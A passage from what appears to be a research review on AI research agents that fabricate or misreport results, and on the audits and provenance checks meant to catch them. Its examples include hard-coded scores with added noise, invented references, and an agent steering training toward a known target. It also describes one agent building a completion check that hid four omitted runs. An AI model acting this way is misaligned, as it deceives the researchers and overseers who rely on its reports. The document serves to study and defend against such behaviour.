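The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. "Fabrication" is used broadly here, since about a quarter of the experiment fabrications were wrongly implemented formulas. In the cases closest to invention, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of an experiment, or mock data replaced real data. These come to about 590 claims, or 8% of the total, calculated from the published shares. In one of these cases, the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5%.

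To test the method, six researchers reviewed the fabrications that the agent, Claude Code, had flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't search for fabrications it had missed, but they also reviewed 337 claims that a second agent, Codex, had flagged in the same papers, and confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code missed at least 47% of the fabrications, so the overall rate of 21.2% is probably too low. Nobody reviewed the "verified" verdicts, and the agent that gave them could see the reported numbers.

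| Source of the papers | Papers | Fabricated claims | Unverifiable claims | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science conference (2025), accepted | 27 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science conference (2025), rejected | 27 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

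AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems, while the conference papers had an AI as their main author and some human involvement. The 11.7% for accepted papers is low only because the agent couldn't check most of their claims. Of the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated. AI reviewers at the conference had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims, mostly because they read the text and not the code.

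Recent agents still have this problem, despite the very low rate for FARS. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine recent agents write 135 follow-up papers to existing research, and 114 of the papers failed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, but six of the nine agents never passed. Eighty-five papers contained numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed.

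*Beyond fabrication* re-examines these papers number by number. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in its sample were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, metric or experiment. Recent agents seem to misreport real numbers much more often than they make numbers up. The failure rate also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra.

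### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, reached a similar result for older systems. They audited 75 papers by five systems, each of which wrote three papers on each of five computing problems. Their Chain-of-Evidence standard requires every claim to have a recorded path back to its source. The audit has four parts:

1. Score verification runs the submitted code again and compares its score with the one in the paper.
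2. Specification violation looks for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by hard-coding answers to known tests.
3. Reference verification looks up every entry in the bibliography.
4. Method-code alignment compares the described method with the code.

Language models make the judgements in the second and fourth checks by majority vote. People also reviewed every flagged result from the first three checks and a sample from the fourth.

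| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Nonexistent references | Papers whose method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | None of 15 | None of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | None of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | None of 159 | 5 of 15 |
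| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | None of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Of 60 scores, 18 didn't reproduce, but Meng and colleagues identify no made-up scores among the causes. In four AI Scientist-v2 papers, the writing stage had used a score from a different version of the program. One of these papers reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because helper files were missing. Most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations came from a mismatch between its workflow and the tasks.

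Invention is much clearer in the references. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote their bibliographies from memory, and 63 of their 423 references didn't exist. The other three systems searched scholarly databases. AI Scientist-v2 and ScientistOne had no invented references, and AutoResearchClaw had three, all from a list of papers built into the system. The auditors designed ScientistOne themselves around the same standard, so its near-perfect results may not carry over to an audit by someone else. Even in this audit, one of its papers described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the code was a fixed routing procedure that used no language model.

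### From writing papers to checking them

The rates above don't apply directly to verification agents. An agent writing a paper has to produce dozens of results, but it can often narrow its question or report something else when an experiment fails. A verification agent usually has to deliver a few specified numbers, so it makes fewer claims but can't easily change what it reports when a run fails.

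Agents probably invent results under similar circumstances, though. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement, and the agents in *PRBench* made up data when their simulations failed. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave seven models a task with an empty dataset. All seven generated synthetic data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, although some disclosed the substitution.

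Verification agents don't always invent results. When they weren't given the papers, both agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested correctly reported that all ten impossible tasks were impossible, perhaps because that counted as a right answer. In Liu and colleagues' reproduction test, agents fabricated results in three of 30 runs, which gives a direct but very rough rate for agents reproducing published work.

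### Running the code again

Rerunning an agent's code exposes a made-up number that no code produced. In 2025, PaperBench had agents replicate machine learning papers from scratch, so graders had the agents' own code. A grader can copy that code into a clean environment, run it without the agent's help and compare the output with the agent's report.

The grader has to allow for noise. Meng and colleagues ran each evaluator five times and accepted a score within 1% of the paper's, or within three standard deviations if that was wider. They left out one of their five problems because its score included running time, which varies between computers.

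Code that really produced the reported result can fail this check too. The AutoResearchClaw programs with missing helper files had worked in their original folders. One AI Scientist-v2 program scored 26.26 with tuned settings but 22.34 in the rerun, because a setting outside the code had switched the tuning off. An agent could avoid many such failures by testing its code in a clean container before submitting it. Whoever runs the check should find out why a rerun failed before calling the number invented.

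Rerunning the code also can't reveal that it generates a score instead of measuring one. The script with the fixed success rate of 0.85 would produce a similar score every time, and its random noise would look like normal variation between runs. A better test is to change the input. For example, a grader could shuffle the training labels of the image classifier and run the agent's code again. With ten equally common classes, a real classifier would fall to about 10% accuracy, while a script that simulates its score would still report about 84%.

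Retraining a large model just for this test could double the cost of the check. But the grader only needs to see a clear drop, not an accurate result, so a short run on a fraction of the images would usually be enough.

### Tracing numbers to a logged run

Tracing a number to its source takes less computing because the experiment runs only once. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) built a system that accepts an agent's claim only if it has a matching record in MLflow, a program for logging machine learning runs. Before the run, an approval gate checks that the agent has specified which run, measurements and files will prove success. Afterwards, a verification gate checks that the run exists, finished and saved those files.

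Chen tested three versions on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. With no gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks without evidence for any of them. Chen reports a false-claim rate of 25% with only the verification gate and 0% with both gates, which verified seven tasks and blocked the eighth.

The improvement from 25% to 0% is doubtful. According to the case descriptions, the verification gate had stopped both claims that Chen counts as false, so neither would have reached a final report. The approval gate mainly prevented wasted runs. Each version also attempted each task only once.

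These gates mostly check that records exist. Checking the measurements themselves is optional, and the example contract accepts any loss (a measure of a model's error) between 0 and 5. A made-up loss of 1.2 would pass if someone had logged a finished run with the right files.

In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticise EviBound for approving such cases. Their system searches the logs for each reported decimal and scans the code for suspicious patterns, such as scores typed in as constants or random data replacing a missing file. On 16 sets of code, logs and reports, these automatic checks blocked five of the seven defective sets, one of them for the wrong reason. They also blocked two of the nine sound ones.

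A Codex auditor with read-only access to the same files made no mistakes in three passes over these sets. The automatic checks therefore mainly save the cost of running a model. Yang and colleagues had also seen these 16 sets when they finalised the rules, which gave the checks an advantage. On 21 new scenarios, all 18 completed runs were sound, so the test couldn't measure how many new defects the checks would catch.

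A match in the logs can also be accidental. In one of the papers re-examined in *Beyond fabrication*, the reported value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but never as the result that the paper's sentence described. A program that only searched for each value accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source. A stricter program, which also compared the words around the number with the labels in the file, was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the others were genuine too, so failing to trace a number is poor evidence that an agent invented it.

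A verification agent reports fewer numbers than a full paper does, so the grader doesn't have to search for them. The grader can require the agent to name the log that each number came from, as Salunkhe and colleagues did in *RECLAIM*. Better still, the system could copy the numbers from the log into the report so that the agent never types a result.

### Logs that the agent can't edit

Tracing is only as reliable as the log. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) explicitly assumes that the system collects its observations by a route the agent can't rewrite. Digital fingerprints can show that nobody has changed a log, but not that it was true in the first place.

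The service that runs the agent's commands should also record them, with their start and end times and their output, on storage that the agent can read but not change. According to *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), ScientistOne does part of this by collecting all raw evaluator outputs in a read-only record, which the writing stage then uses. Someone still has to inspect the code, because a protected log will also record the output of a script that makes up its score.

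Checking a log also requires something to compare it with. Waks and Glocker propose study contracts, in which a person approves the question, data, comparisons, metrics and a list of expected runs before the work starts. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent must account for all 24. For the image classifier, the list might contain five runs of the new method and five of the baseline. If the agent reports ten accuracies but the log contains only nine finished runs, one accuracy doesn't correspond to a finished run.

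The list of runs used to check completion has to come from the approved plan. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

To test the idea, Waks and Glocker made eight pairs of study records, one sound and one with a planted fault. A program that could see the approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language models then judged the records without the plan. In 144 judgments of faulty records, they flagged 104 and abstained or failed to return a usable answer in the other 40.

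The models were much better at noticing contradictions than omissions. Of the 18 models, 17 flagged that two methods had unequal training budgets, but only one flagged a missing file of measurements, and only two flagged a missing description of how the data had been split. Omissions are understandably harder to notice, because a reader has to know what the study required.

The comparison suggests that a grader given only the finished report will often fail to detect that a run never took place. It doesn't show how much the contract itself helps, because Waks and Glocker wrote the faults, gave the program the right rule for each one and gave the models less information.

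### When replication is the training task

These checks matter more when an agent learns from its score. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes Faraday, a model trained on 242 replication tasks. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to recreate the figure, usually with a smaller experiment. The result is hidden only in the supplied copy of the paper, and the agent has internet access.

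A second model judges the agent's work. It sees the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of what the agent did, and it can rerun the code. It scores five qualities from 0 to 1: how closely the agent's figure matches the original, how well the figure supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment follows the paper, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent acted with integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores. The agent can't see the scoring guide, so it can't as easily aim for particular criteria.

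Because the scores are averaged, integrity counts for only a fifth of the reward. Suppose an agent invents a perfect-looking figure, and the judge notices and gives the agent zero for the experiment and integrity but full marks for the rest. The agent scores 0.6. An honest agent that runs the right experiment but gets a completely different figure could lose the marks for the match and the claim, and would also score 0.6. If the judge misses one invented figure in five, inventing figures scores 0.68 on average, and training would favour it.

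A real judge would probably give partial marks and might penalise an invented figure more heavily. But a stricter rule would remove the problem. *RECLAIM* sets the score for the whole run to zero when a number is copied. If that rule also covered invented numbers, the same invention would score only 0.2 on average.

After training, Faraday scored higher overall than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it only matched Claude on integrity and on following the paper's method. In several examples, the other agents hard-coded an outcome that Faraday produced by running the experiment. The researchers chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

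### Whether provenance can replace the barrier

Hiding the expected value may seem unnecessary if every reported number has to come from a logged run of inspected code. A good provenance check would reject both copied and invented numbers, since neither comes from such a run. The agent could then keep the full paper, which would help it find its mistakes.

The objection holds for copying and invention, but not when an agent runs the experiment and keeps adjusting it until the known result appears. One of Faraday's tasks was to recreate a figure in which small neural networks learn to produce a regular rectangular signal. Training didn't work at first. The GPT-5.5 agent then used the network's starting values and extra training objectives to steer it towards the desired behaviour, and selected a saved version that showed the result. A log would show that real code produced the figure.

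A calculation shows how much a visible target can matter. Suppose the paper's 84.3% is wrong and the classifier really reaches about 81.0%. The paper doesn't specify several settings, and reasonable choices for them give results normally distributed around 81.0% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The grader accepts anything within half a point of 84.3%.

| What the agent does | Chance of confirming the wrong result |
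|---|---|
| Tries one choice of settings and reports the result | 7% |
| Tries 20 and reports the highest, without knowing the target | 9% |
| Tries up to 20 and stops at the first match with a visible target | 78% |

All three agents could submit a genuine log of the run that produced their number, so a check that only traces each number to a run would accept all three. Hiding the expected result lowers the third agent's chance of confirming the error to about that of the other two.

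A study contract would narrow the gap because the log would have to include all 20 attempts. But an honest agent may also need 20 attempts to work out a setting that the paper omits. The auditor would have to decide whether the agent stopped because it had found the right setting or because it had reached 84.3%. Waks and Glocker suggest approving the permitted changes and stopping rules in advance, though they have implemented only a small part of this. Hiding the value prevents the agent from using it as a reason to stop.

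The neural network example also shows a limit of hiding the value. The value was missing from the agent's copy of the paper, but the agent still knew what the network was supposed to do, and that was enough to give it a result to aim for.

Provenance alone may be enough when the agent has nothing to adjust, such as when it runs the authors' code with a single command and fixed settings. When the agent has to write the code from a methods section, it makes many choices that could change the result, so the expected value should stay hidden until the agent submits its number.
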